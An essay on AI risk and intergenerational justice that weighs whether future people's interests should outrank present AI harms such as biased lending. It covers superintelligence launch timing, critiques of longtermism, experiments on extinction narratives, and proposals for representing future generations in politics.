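The case based on the lives of people alive today is strongest if the catastrophe comes soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers scenarios in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, becomes available now or in five, ten or twenty years. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, writes about his chances of reaching 65 before an AI apocalypse kills him. In an older survey cited by Shulman and Thornley, machine learning researchers gave an even chance that by 2059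 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

If AI killed everyone in 2031, more than 90% of the dead would be people alive today, assuming today's birth rate continues. The share would be nearly three-quarters in 2046 and about three-fifths in 2059. People not yet born would make up most of the dead only from the late 2060s.

A catastrophe in the next few years would kill about two billion children. It would also kill data workers and loan applicants whom AI systems wrongly reject, so their advocates also have reason to prevent it. Still, someone who cannot pay this month's rent may reasonably want help with that first. Future people's claims matter most when a danger is remote, but today's policies are least likely to affect remote dangers.

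### Giving later people less weight

In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek defend giving less weight to wellbeing the further it lies in the future, though they don't think later lives are worth less. Their reason is that people can help those who come after them but not those who came before, which affects how to share care fairly.

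Beard and Kaczmarek imagine two collapsed mineshafts. In one, two miners can save a third. In the other, 200 miners can save up to 100 others. Miners can move from the first shaft to the second but not back. They think the two miners have a stronger duty to save the third, because hardly anyone else can. People alive today are like the two miners. Nobody born later can help the poor of 2026, whereas the poor of 2150 can get help from both us and their own contemporaries.

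Beard and Kaczmarek think it unfair to demand every sacrifice that would do more good later. Investments grow, so almost any amount taken from the present could produce a larger benefit in the future. They suggest that it is fair to ask present people to make a sacrifice if the future benefit exceeds it by more than the long-term interest rate.

Beard and Kaczmarek think this view only slightly reduces our reasons to work on extinction risk. Small improvements to life in the year 100,000 would hardly count, but whether there are any people at all would still matter a great deal. Preventing extinction would also become more important relative to other long-term projects, such as settling the stars sooner.

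The reduction is not small by longtermist standards. Suppose that population and wellbeing stay constant and we discount wellbeing by 1% a year. All future wellbeing is then worth 100 years of wellbeing at today's level. People alive now will receive about a third of that, so people born later together count for only about twice as much as the living, instead of ten thousand times as much. With the discount, the research that cuts the risk by one in ten million is worth about 2,500 lives, and the government should still repair the AI system.

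Beard and Kaczmarek are right that the case for reducing the risk still holds, but mainly because people alive today have so much to lose. They add that many of the catastrophes we face come from a rush towards advanced technology. It is less clear whether people alive today should want to slow that rush, because some of them stand to gain from it.

### Getting richer sooner

AI might make people richer and might let them live longer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, mostly studies the first possibility. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to the average American, roughly six times what she consumes in a year. Jones shows that continuing to use AI is worth the risk as long as this multiple is below the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Here that ratio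 is ten, so the average American should accept the risk. At a 2% annual risk the ratio is five, and she should stop using AI at once.

As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should eventually stop running the AI. If extra money loses its value slowly, they run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses its value faster, they stop after four and a half years, become 57% richer and accept a 4% chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the risk figures for illustration.

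Poorer people should accept more risk in this model. In the version with the 4% result, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only two and a half times her consumption. She would accept the 2% annual risk that the average American refuses, and would continue for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10%. Most people in the world consume less than she does. If the model is roughly right, a cautious AI policy designed in Washington may suit rich people better than poor ones, even before considering the unborn.

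Counting future people does not change Jones's results. He assumes that every later generation enjoys the higher income if humanity survives, so future people share the gains and losses in the same proportion as the living, and their numbers cancel out. But his simplest model treats the growth as lost for ever if people do not use the AI. If the same growth could come fifty years later and more safely, people in 2150 would lose almost nothing by the delay. Tom Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), lets safety improve during a pause. After he corrected an error in his code in 2025, pausing was best in some cases.

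Jones finds that large existential risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates, because the gain and the loss are then both in years of life.

### Living longer, or waiting

Bostrom bases his 2026 paper on this possibility. He once argued that very long delays could be right if they made humanity's survival more likely, but in this paper he deliberately counts only people who already exist. He compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People now have about 40 years left on average, and this would rise to about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. In that case, launching it immediately gives people more expected years than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

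In a less extreme example, the interests of present and future people differ. Suppose a woman has 40 years left and would have 200 if advanced AI went well. Developers can launch now, with some risk of killing everyone, or wait until they can launch safely, which will be after her death. If the risk is *x*, launching now gives her (1 − *x*) × 200 expected years, which is more than 40 whenever *x* is below 80%. People born after the safe launch would get 200 years for certain if developers waited. The table compares her expected years with theirs, counting a person who never exists as having zero years.

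| Risk that a launch now kills everyone | Gain to the living person from launching now | Loss to each later person | Later people needed to cancel one living person's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 158 years | 2 years | 79 |
| 10% | 140 years | 20 years | 7 |
| 50% | 60 years | 100 years | 0.6 |
| 80% | None | 160 years | None |

At a 10% risk, about 58 billion later people would be enough to outweigh everyone alive. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of the number of future people is more than a thousand times that. But later people outweigh the living only if never existing is a loss. They would have a clearer complaint if a failed launch left them living under permanent AI control.

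Developers could usually delay a launch by months or years, so Bostrom lets the risk fall as safety research advances and asks how long to wait. If the risk is 20% now and falls by a tenth each year, then under his basic formula people alive today should wait about eight months, until the risk is about 19%. Waiting another year would cut the risk by roughly two percentage points, but people would face about the same chance of dying before a launch that would have gone well.

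The result depends heavily on the assumed death rate. To represent 40 years of remaining life, Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. That implies more than 200 million deaths a year among people alive today, while his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million. Most people die late in life, so a typical person can wait longer than the formula suggests. At roughly the actual death rate, the same reasoning implies that people alive today should wait about nine years, until the risk is under 8%.

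Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait much longer. Beard and Kaczmarek cite the economist Nicholas Stern's assumption of a 0.1% annual chance of extinction from other causes. If that is the only danger in waiting, the best time to launch is in 29 years, when the risk from launching has fallen to about 1%.

### What the example leaves out

Most people don't value their 150th year as much as their next one. If we discount future years by 3%, as Bostrom does in many of his calculations, the woman in the example should accept a risk of up to 30% rather than 80%. He also considers the view that about seventy years make a full life, which would favour later launches because the young would have the most to lose. He rejects it because people might want many more years if they stayed healthy.

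The example also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gives priority to the badly off should move faster. But poor people gain from the launch only if they can get the treatment. If it goes to rich countries first, a poor data worker bears the same risk of extinction as an executive and may die before she can get it. Bostrom leaves most questions about who would benefit outside his paper.

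A patient chooses surgery for herself, but launching superintelligence would make the choice for everyone, including healthy 20-year-olds who would rather wait and people who would refuse at any age. Most patients also care what happens to their children after they die. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic complained that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not call the perspective of existing people the correct one, but thought it could be part of a more complex view. Haggstrom objects more strongly, because he reads the paper as a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

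Even people who want to wait should care how governments enforce a delay. Bostrom warns that a ban with an exemption for national security could push the work into the military, and that enforcing a ban could require controls that move the world towards totalitarianism. He suggests moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing for months or a few years, because researchers will probably learn most about safety once they can test the system itself.

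Future people would want that pause too, and might want it to last decades. At the present death rate, about 620 million people, some 7.5% of everyone alive, would die during a ten-year delay. If AI could have saved all of them, the living gain from the delay only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 7.5 percentage points. People who care only about humanity's survival should want the delay if it cuts the risk by more than about one point, the chance of extinction from other causes over those ten years. A delay that cuts the risk by three points would therefore improve humanity's chances of survival but leave people alive today worse off. The disenfranchisement argument matters most for decisions like this one, about how fast to develop AI and how much risk to accept to save people who would otherwise die waiting.

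## Does the argument misuse the language of justice and push present claims aside?

Campaigners for justice have asked one another to wait in the past. In May 1865, the American abolitionist Wendell Phillips told supporters of women's suffrage that votes for freed slaves had to come first. Elizabeth Cady Stanton replied by asking whether he thought the African race consisted entirely of men. Phillips and Stanton were both speaking for people who could not vote, and Black women were among both the freed slaves and the women seeking suffrage. American women waited another 55 years for a constitutional right to vote.

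According to the disenfranchisement argument, people whom AI harms today should wait for people not yet born. Critics object that the argument uses the language of movements whose members spoke for themselves, and that it reduces a real person's claim to a tiny part of an enormous sum. They also say that it suits rich donors and AI companies and leaves out the debts people owe for past wrongs. Most of these critics are attacking longtermism in general.

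### Borrowed words

MacAskill presents longtermism as an extension of civil rights and women's suffrage. Suffragettes marched and went to prison for the vote, and enslaved people escaped, rebelled and wrote books. Future people cannot do any of this, so one could object that the comparison gives their cause moral credit that others earned by fighting for their own rights.

The closest published version of this objection seems to be criticism of how MacAskill tells the history of abolition. On Crooked Timber, the philosopher Eric Schliesser points out that MacAskill focuses mostly on Benjamin Lay, the Quaker he treats as a model, and never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led a successful revolution of enslaved people in Haiti. Schliesser says MacAskill credits the end of slavery to moral change rather than to revolution, war or payments to slave owners. Kent and Lazarus (2024), in *What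 We Owe the Past*, add that MacAskill leaves out Lay's politics. According to the biography MacAskill relies on, Lay wanted to abolish slavery as part of a wider rejection of the values of the marketplace.

MacAskill anticipates some of this. He writes that a full history would cover countless acts of resistance by enslaved people, and he names Frederick Douglass, Sojourner Truth and Harriet Tubman. But he wants to explain why people who benefited from slavery turned against it, since it is no mystery why enslaved people did. This is a sensible question for a longtermist, because a movement for the unborn can only consist of people like Lay, who campaign on behalf of others.

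A movement for future generations also can't include the people it represents. White abolitionists told Frederick Douglass to stick to the facts of his life and leave the philosophy to them, but he refused and later founded his own newspaper. If campaigners today misjudge what people in 2150 will want, nobody from 2150 can correct them. Guardianship is therefore a better comparison than suffrage, since a baby's inheritance can be protected without the baby campaigning for it. But a good guardian usually isn't entitled to put her ward ahead of other people's children, so guardianship gives less support to the conclusion that future people come first.

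Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, makes nearly the opposite complaint. She calls it "farcical" for MacAskill to suggest that longtermism brings a long-neglected concern for the future into social thought. In her view, the environmental movement and the anti-racist movements linked to it have been fighting for "a just and livable future" all along. A defender of the disenfranchisement argument can agree, since campaigns such as those against facial recognition may protect future people too. But agreeing makes it harder to argue that such work should come second.

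### One claim in a very large sum

Suppose a lender's AI system wrongly refuses a woman a loan. Her complaint is serious on its own, but looks trivial beside trillions of future lives. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues describe how talk of annihilation in public debate makes misinformation, lost creative work and threats to privacy look inconsequential, and leads people to ask why anyone should worry about biased algorithms. According to *What We Owe the Future*, a June 2026 essay with the same title as MacAskill's book, future people "always win" this kind of calculation because there are so many more of them.

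Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, argues that longtermist thinking makes the future so important that the past and people alive now hardly count. He quotes Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> would be worth 10<sup>20</sup> lives. That requires expecting at least 10<sup>40</sup> future people. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of 10<sup>14</sup>, the same cut in risk is worth a millionth of one life, and the refused borrower's claim easily outweighs it. So the erasure Kessler describes depends heavily on which population estimate people use.

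Using a lower estimate would not satisfy Crary, who thinks this way of adding up wellbeing can't register injustice. Two women, for example, might each fail to get a $5,000 loan. One applied on the day the lender ran out of money. The other lives in a neighbourhood where banks refused to lend for decades, and the AI system gives its residents low scores because few of them have a record of repaying loans. The two women may lose the same amount of wellbeing, but only one has suffered an injustice, and we need to know the history to see which. Crary argues that anyone who judges outcomes from a detached, universal standpoint will miss this difference.

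Crary's objection is stronger against the argument from numbers than against the disenfranchisement argument, which is about who has power over whom. A defender can say that future people's lack of a say also concerns how people relate to one another, not how much wellbeing there is. Crary could answer that this takes the form of a complaint about injustice but lacks the history of mistreatment that usually lies behind one.

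Jecker and colleagues accept that the trillions of people who may live in the future count too, but say that ethics is more than "doing the math". The 2026 essay argues that we should try to leave our grandchildren as many choices as we had, and describes us as their trustees. A defender might ask what these critics would do when protecting later people is expensive. Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), by Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, does address this. They agree that we should spend something on deflecting asteroids, but think it would be absurd to spend a quarter of all human resources on it. They ask who should make such sacrifices, and who gets to decide.

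A defender can also reply that extinction would kill the refused borrower, so work to prevent it is partly for her. This is true, but if the work adds only two minutes to her life, as in the earlier example, she might prefer the loan.

Governments also routinely add up people's interests and compare the totals. When a health service decides not to buy an expensive drug, the patients who needed it lose out to a larger number of others. They still have a claim as long as the service owes them an explanation and they can appeal. The refused borrower loses her claim only if people treat the size of the future population as a complete answer to it.

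A defender could avoid the problem by comparing people one at a time instead of adding up their claims. But then the borrower usually has the stronger claim, as the patients refused treatment did in the earlier example. To put extinction first in cases like hers, the defender has to add up claims, which is what the critics object to.

### Who gains from the argument

Future people can't make demands, whereas a data worker can ask for higher pay and a person wrongly arrested because of facial recognition can sue. That makes future people a convenient cause for anyone who wants to look concerned about AI without giving much up.

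Kaspersen and Wallach ask readers to imagine a billionaire who has invested in a technology that does some harm now and might one day wipe out humanity. He worries that governments will regulate the present harms and reduce his profits. So he pays to raise the profile of thinkers who focus on the distant danger, hoping the public will relax about everything else once it believes somebody is dealing with the big threat. Kaspersen and Wallach say this strategy is particularly evident in AI, and that the institutes working on future AI risks get much of their money from the same billionaires who are building advanced AI. They have no doubt that MacAskill and others like him mean well.

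Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with money and time. Crary thinks donors like it because it never questions how they got rich, and lets them see themselves as saviours of the world rather than part of what is wrong with it. Her explanation does not require anyone to have a strategy. Her main example is Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's charitable fund had committed $14 million to MacAskill's main organisation and $15 million to another that he advised. But she regards the fraud at FTX as secondary, and would make the same criticism of donors who had broken no law.

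The 2026 essay describes leaders who claim to act for humanity's future as trustees whom nobody appointed. Nobody can hold them to account, because the people they claim to serve do not exist yet. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) quotes a related criticism from one of its own authors, that when wealthy groups in the global North talk about existential risk, they draw more investment into the digital economy at the expense of people already suffering from colonial injustices.

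Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres think that ideas about future people also help explain why companies are building advanced AI. In their paper, which DAIR introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they treat longtermism as one of seven related ideologies, including transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of their bodies. They connect these ideologies to eugenics. Kessler adds that the largest estimates of the future population include digital minds as well as humans. So a belief in a vast and wonderful future can be a reason to build powerful AI quickly as well as a reason for caution, and nobody in that future can object to either use. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether a single label for all seven ideologies is informative.

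None of this shows that the disenfranchisement argument is wrong. Research funded by a tobacco company might be right that wood smoke damages people's lungs, but we would check it carefully and ask what the company was not funding. It is reasonable to treat an AI executive's estimate of extinction risk the same way. But a company that doesn't want mandatory safety tests also gains if lawmakers decide that extinction is science fiction, and critics of AI compete for grants and attention just as longtermists do.

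The claim that talk of extinction protects the industry also needs evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into steps and doubts most of them. For example, critics say that talk of extinction brought hype and investment to AI, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. Companies also publicly express strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. But the paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract governments from present harms.

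One useful test in the 2026 essay is whether the people making the argument also bear the sacrifice. A developer that supports a law that could stop it from releasing its own model does better on this test than one that pays for safety research while lobbying against rules on biased hiring software. We can't use the test to estimate how likely extinction is, but it can help us decide whose estimates to trust.

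### Debts to the past

Kent and Lazarus say that what we owe the future is "predicated on what we owe the past". Their point is mainly about how we think, rather than a call for reparations. They take it from Walter Benjamin, a German critic who died in 1940 while trying to escape the Nazis. Benjamin imagined an angel who faces the past and sees wreckage piling up. The angel would like to stay and repair it, but a storm, which people call progress, blows him backwards into the future. Kent and Lazarus think that remembering the struggles of oppressed people can show us other ways to live. They complain that MacAskill expects the future to have much the same economic system as the present, and so never asks whether that system is causing the dangers he describes.

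Kessler also draws on Benjamin, and applies his ideas to money. One of Kessler's examples is the Codrington Plantation in Barbados, where enslaved people's work helped enrich All Souls College in Oxford. He objects when people who want to protect the future propose giving more resources to universities like Oxford without asking how those universities became rich.

He supports this with a passage from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are more productive and innovative. If those countries grew rich partly by exploiting poor ones, this reasoning favours their people because of advantages they gained through injustice. Crary reports that Beckstead has since added a note in which he denies that lives in rich countries are worth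 more in themselves and says that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. His original reasoning is about effects on future people's wellbeing, so a defender of the disenfranchisement argument doesn't have to accept it.

If we read the objection as a demand for repair, a defender can point out that someone has to be alive to receive it. If AI killed everyone in 2060, nobody could repay the descendants of enslaved people. That is a good reason to prevent extinction, but it doesn't justify delaying repair. A man who owes his neighbour money can't put off paying because he is busy protecting their street from fire, unless he really can't afford both.

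Descendants' claims to repair and the claims of future people also both face the non-identity problem, because someone whose great-great-grandparents were enslaved would almost certainly never have been born without slavery. A critic who uses this problem to dismiss the claims of people in 2150 will find it hard to defend the descendants' claims. But every descendant who asks for repair is alive, unlike people who never exist.

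Past wrongs also continue into the future, as when unfair lending becomes entrenched. So the objection gives us a reason to care about the future people who will inherit unrepaired injustices. It supports fixing unfair systems before they become entrenched more than it supports putting the prevention of extinction first.

### Who is harming whom

Effective altruists have argued online about whether longtermism harms non-white people. Critics said that many people in the movement had moved their money or careers from global poverty to long-term risks, and that the poor people who lost out were mostly non-white. Defenders replied that extinction would kill billions of non-white people and prevent many more from being born. On their view, critics who ignore future people are ignoring most of the non-white people who will ever live.

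The exchange can't settle anything, as the earlier choice between repairing the health system and paying for safety research shows. Assume that 80% of people in every group, living or future, are not white. If only people alive now count, the repair saves 8,000 non-white people and the research about 660. If we also count 10<sup>14</sup> future people, the research saves about eight million. Taking race into account changes neither comparison. Critics and defenders disagree about whether to count future people, and race makes no difference to which of them is right.

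Unequal shares would make a difference. If a faulty AI system harms mostly Black people because its designers tested it mostly on white patients, the critics have a stronger complaint, but it is about how those people were treated, not how many of them there are. Critics in the online exchange made this kind of complaint when they said they were concerned about unequal effects, not racist motives.

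Defenders often add that many future people will be poor, or will belong to groups that are marginalised now. Critics answer that hardly any future people will be poor by today's standards if the world keeps getting richer. Even if many are poor, that is not yet a reason to prioritise preventing extinction. Poverty is a reason to help the people who will suffer it. Preventing extinction ensures that there will be people, but it doesn't make any of them less poor.

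There may be a middle position. Law, Syropoulos and Earp have called for a "multigenerational bioethics" that deals with existential risk and equity together. In practice, this could mean asking about fairness within and between generations at the same time. Before a hospital installed an AI system to decide which patients doctors see first, for example, its ethics committee would ask whether the system misses signs of illness in Black patients, whether its errors would enter the records that train later systems, and whether doctors in twenty years could still work without it. The same repair would often help both present and future patients. The approach works less well when the two kinds of fairness conflict, as in the choice between the repair and the safety research, because someone still has to decide how much each counts.

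### Do warnings about extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Critics who raise the erasure objection also make a factual claim, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

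Participants in one group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, such as bias or misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

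The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table compares the same people's views of immediate harms with those of the control group. The number in brackets is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi registered. Without the correction, three or four of that many would pass the usual 5% test by luck alone.

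| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 1%) | Not asked | +0.12 (22%) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 (37%) | +0.07 (71%) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 (5.1%) | +0.11 (67%) |

The only drop was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter slightly less. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance and did not appear in the larger third experiment. The clearest effect was in the first experiment, where reading about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harms. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

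These results are good evidence that reading one frightening article doesn't make people forget about biased algorithms, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such articles. The participants take surveys on a website called Prolific and may not be typical of the public, although Hoes and Gilardi balanced them for gender and political views. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes says only that talk of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

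People can also become more worried about one thing without becoming less worried about another, but governments and donors have limited time and money. A parliamentary committee that spends a week on extinction has a week less for everything else, and a foundation can't give the same dollar to two causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats it as an open question whether one concern displaces another in funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can obscure well-documented harms.

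*Big bang, low bar* recounts that extinction came up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords has said that fears for human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from immediate problems. Its examples of near-term security risks included cyber attacks and terrorist content. The same paper argues that this list of immediate harms does not capture the position of the global South either, and mentions misinformation in Kenya. So even when governments put present harms first, they may still leave out the people for whom critics of longtermism want to speak.

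Campaigners have their own reasons to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They also argue that the public becomes more concerned when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and they tested messages on 1,063 people to check this. One of the four researchers works for the Centre for Future Generations. If they are right, someone who wants the public to care about the unborn may do better to talk about harms to people alive now. But a campaign that used people's fears for their jobs mainly to win support for work on extinction would again be open to the charge of misuse.

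### Money and law

Critics often cite what wealthy donors spend. Müller and Spielkamp attribute $336 million in AI alignment funding to Open Philanthropy, and Kessler reports that it has given $480 million to causes it labels longtermist. Kaspersen and Wallach say, without giving figures, that it is much harder, perhaps impossible, to get money for research on profitable AI systems that harm society now.

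Spending on present harms and on extinction risk would be difficult to compare fairly, because much of the work on present harms doesn't have "AI" in its name. A lawyer who sues a landlord over unfair tenant-screening software may work for a general civil rights group, and an official who investigates a biased lender may work for a regulator that predates AI. Money labelled as AI safety is much easier to count. So even if the total for extinction risk turned out to be larger, that might only reflect what people had counted.

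We would also need to know where the money would have gone otherwise. Crary says that effective altruists at first concentrated on poverty in the global South and on animals in factory farms, and that longtermism draws attention away from both. If so, the people who lose most when a donor changes priorities are probably those who would have received mosquito nets, rather than refused borrowers or data workers. At $4,000 for each life saved, $480 million would save about 120,000 people. Open Philanthropy has spent heavily on global health, so we can't assume that all of this money would otherwise have paid for nets. But the objection is stronger when it is about the global poor than when it is about victims of biased algorithms, because it doesn't depend on donors having ever planned to help those victims.

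Concern about extinction has not crowded out everything else in recent laws. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned practices such as social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people on their behaviour and treat them badly as a result. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include loss of control under an accompanying code of practice. The main rules on AI in hiring and lending apply later. A critic could say that refused borrowers have been told to wait again, but companies using AI to hire or lend also asked for more time, and their request has little to do with future people.

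In late September 2025, California's governor signed a law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Two days later, state rules against discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect. Lawmakers can therefore address both kinds of harm, at least on paper. But the dates don't show how much money or staff each measure has, or which rules officials will enforce when they are short of both. A survey of public concern can't show that either.

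The California law also shows that lawmakers have little need to invoke future generations in order to act. It defines a catastrophic risk by what a single incident could do, such as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars of damage. Most of the people it protects are alive now, and some of them apply for jobs through automated hiring systems.

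## Who can speak for future people about AI?

Californians who dislike their state's law on catastrophic AI risk can vote against the legislators who passed it. If they couldn't, the legislators would just be people with opinions about what Californians need. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey, in *Enfranchising the future*, start from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's definition of representation as making absent people present in some sense. When Congress bans something, we can say that Americans have banned it, but when a guardian sells a baby's house, we don't attribute the decision to the baby.

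On the traditional view, a representative must be authorised by the people she represents or answer to them afterwards, and her actions must match their interests reasonably well. People born in 2150 cannot appoint, complain about or dismiss anyone in 2026. A proxy who knew their interests exactly might make up for this, but people in 2150 will also disagree with one another. Some parents will presumably want AI systems to teach their children and others will hate the idea, so anyone who says what future people want from AI has probably taken sides among them.

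*The Politics of Non‐Existence* (Setälä, 2024) distinguishes misrepresenting future people from neglecting them. Misrepresentation means getting their interests wrong, sometimes on purpose. Setälä's examples of doubtful goals that leaders might pursue in their name include preserving disputed cultural values and rebuilding an empire. Negligence means knowing roughly what their interests are and ignoring them. Better forecasts help with misrepresentation but do little about negligence. A minister who knows that an AI system could entrench unfair lending for fifty years may still approve it because the bank employs people in her constituency.

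### Representatives whom nobody elected

Some theorists think a representative doesn't need the consent of the people she represents. According to Andrew Rehfeld, it is enough that the relevant audience accepts her in that role, as other governments accept whoever controls a country's army. Courts have accepted representatives of future people. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children, acting through their parents, sue for themselves and for later generations to stop the government licensing timber cutting. In 2015 the environmental foundation Urgenda won a case about greenhouse gases in a Dutch court, which accepted that Urgenda could act for future people because its statutes committed it to a more sustainable society.

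A court would find AI harder than climate change. Suppose a foundation whose statutes mention the survival of humanity sues to stop a company from training a model, and another whose statutes mention the prosperity of later generations asks to join the case on the company's side. Both would pass the Dutch test for standing about as well as Urgenda did. The judges would have to decide what future people want before deciding which foundation speaks for them.

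Independent offices for future generations rely on what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls indicative representation. A jury stands for the public because a few ordinary people who have heard the evidence will probably decide as the public would. An office for future generations is supposed to work in the same way, with experts, a clear brief and some distance from politicians. Its main weakness is its limited independence, since politicians appoint its head, set its budget and can close it.

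An office for AI would also have trouble with its brief. A brief to minimise extinction risk would be clear, but whoever wrote it would already have decided that extinction comes first. A brief to weigh all of future people's interests in AI would leave its staff to decide what matters most, and expertise in machine learning wouldn't help them much with that.

Others would reserve seats in parliament. Under one proposal, every voter would get a second vote to fill about 5% of the seats with specialists in the interests of future people, and these specialists could delay legislation. Andrew Dobson would let only members of environmental organisations choose these representatives or stand for the seats, arguing that they know and care more about the future than most people. Critics answer that environmentalists are not diverse enough and that giving some citizens extra votes is undemocratic.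 For AI, the choice of electorate would largely determine the policy, because the advocates Bliss interviewed would elect people who put preventing extinction first and supporters of AlgorithmWatch would not.

Young people will live longer with the results of decisions about AI, which might make them seem a more neutral choice. The case for them as proxies relies on surrogate representation, in which someone speaks for people who never voted for her but who share her interests or characteristics, as gay legislators sometimes do for gay people in other districts. But today's twenty-year-olds will probably be dead by 2150 too. Studies disagree about whether young people care more about the future than old people do, and young politicians also need to win the next election. John, in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, proposes assemblies of young citizens who would have to answer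 later for their decisions.

*Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* (2022) argues that future people should be represented by proxies they could be expected to accept, and so by people who have had similar experiences and are motivated to act for them. It concludes that communities already harmed by climate change fit best.

If the same test works for AI, the best proxies for future people who may live under unfair or unaccountable AI systems are people who live under them now, such as the woman whose lender's software refused her a loan. She knows what it is like when nobody can explain or reverse a decision. Critics of the disenfranchisement argument want to protect people like her, and on this view she would also speak for future people. The test is less useful for extinction, which nobody has experienced, though she has as good a reason as anyone to want to avoid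 it.

### Asking citizens to imagine the future

John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, propose permanent "futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 citizens. Governments would choose the members at random, pay them about as much as legislators, and give them roughly two years to advise on long-term questions. Random selection removes the need to win votes or raise money. An assembly's advice can matter even without legal force. Ireland's 100-member assembly of 2016 led to the referendum that ended the country's constitutional ban on abortion.

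Instructions may also change how people think. In research from Kochi, Japan, a sizeable minority of parents switched from their usual party when asked to vote on behalf of their children. In a Japanese method called future design, half the participants play people from the future. In one exercise they wore special clothes for the role, and their group's policy priorities changed. Setälä thinks that something like this, combined with open discussion, is probably the only way to approximate a conversation between generations.

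She also concedes that if most members of an assembly would lose from a policy that helps later people, claims made on behalf of those people are unlikely to count for much, and nobody from the future can object. Citizens waiting for a cure that AI might discover could find it hard to play a future person who would prefer them to wait longer.

Future design has a further problem when the subject is extinction. Participants imagine themselves living in, say, 2060 and looking back, which assumes that people still exist then. They can describe life under an AI system that nobody can switch off, but they cannot play people who were never born. The method therefore gives future people a voice in only three of the four outcomes compared earlier, those where humanity survives.

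### A verdict thirty years later

Elections work partly because politicians know that voters will judge them. John's *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* tries to give future people a similar way to judge decision-makers. In the simplest version, a panel in 2056 would set pension bonuses for members of a 2026 futures assembly, based on how well those members had looked after the people of 2056.

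Thirty years is short by longtermist standards, so John makes the scheme repeat. The 2056 assembly judges the 2026 assembly, the 2086 assembly judges the 2056 assembly, and each is judged partly on how well it judged its predecessor. Members in 2056 want a good verdict in 2086, so they should reward policies that people in 2086 will approve of. Members in 2026 can work this out, so they should look sixty years ahead instead of thirty. The chain could in principle go on indefinitely.

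If everyone knows which assembly will be the last, that assembly has no bonus to lose. It might reward its predecessor carelessly, and each earlier assembly, foreseeing this, would have less reason to behave well. John thinks a final panel with a strong sense of justice could prevent this, since juries do their job without a bonus. If nobody knows which assembly is last, cooperation is possible, but so is corruption, since every assembly could pay its predecessor in full and expect its successor to do the same. John expects the public to abolish a corrupt scheme, which would cost assembly members their bonuses.

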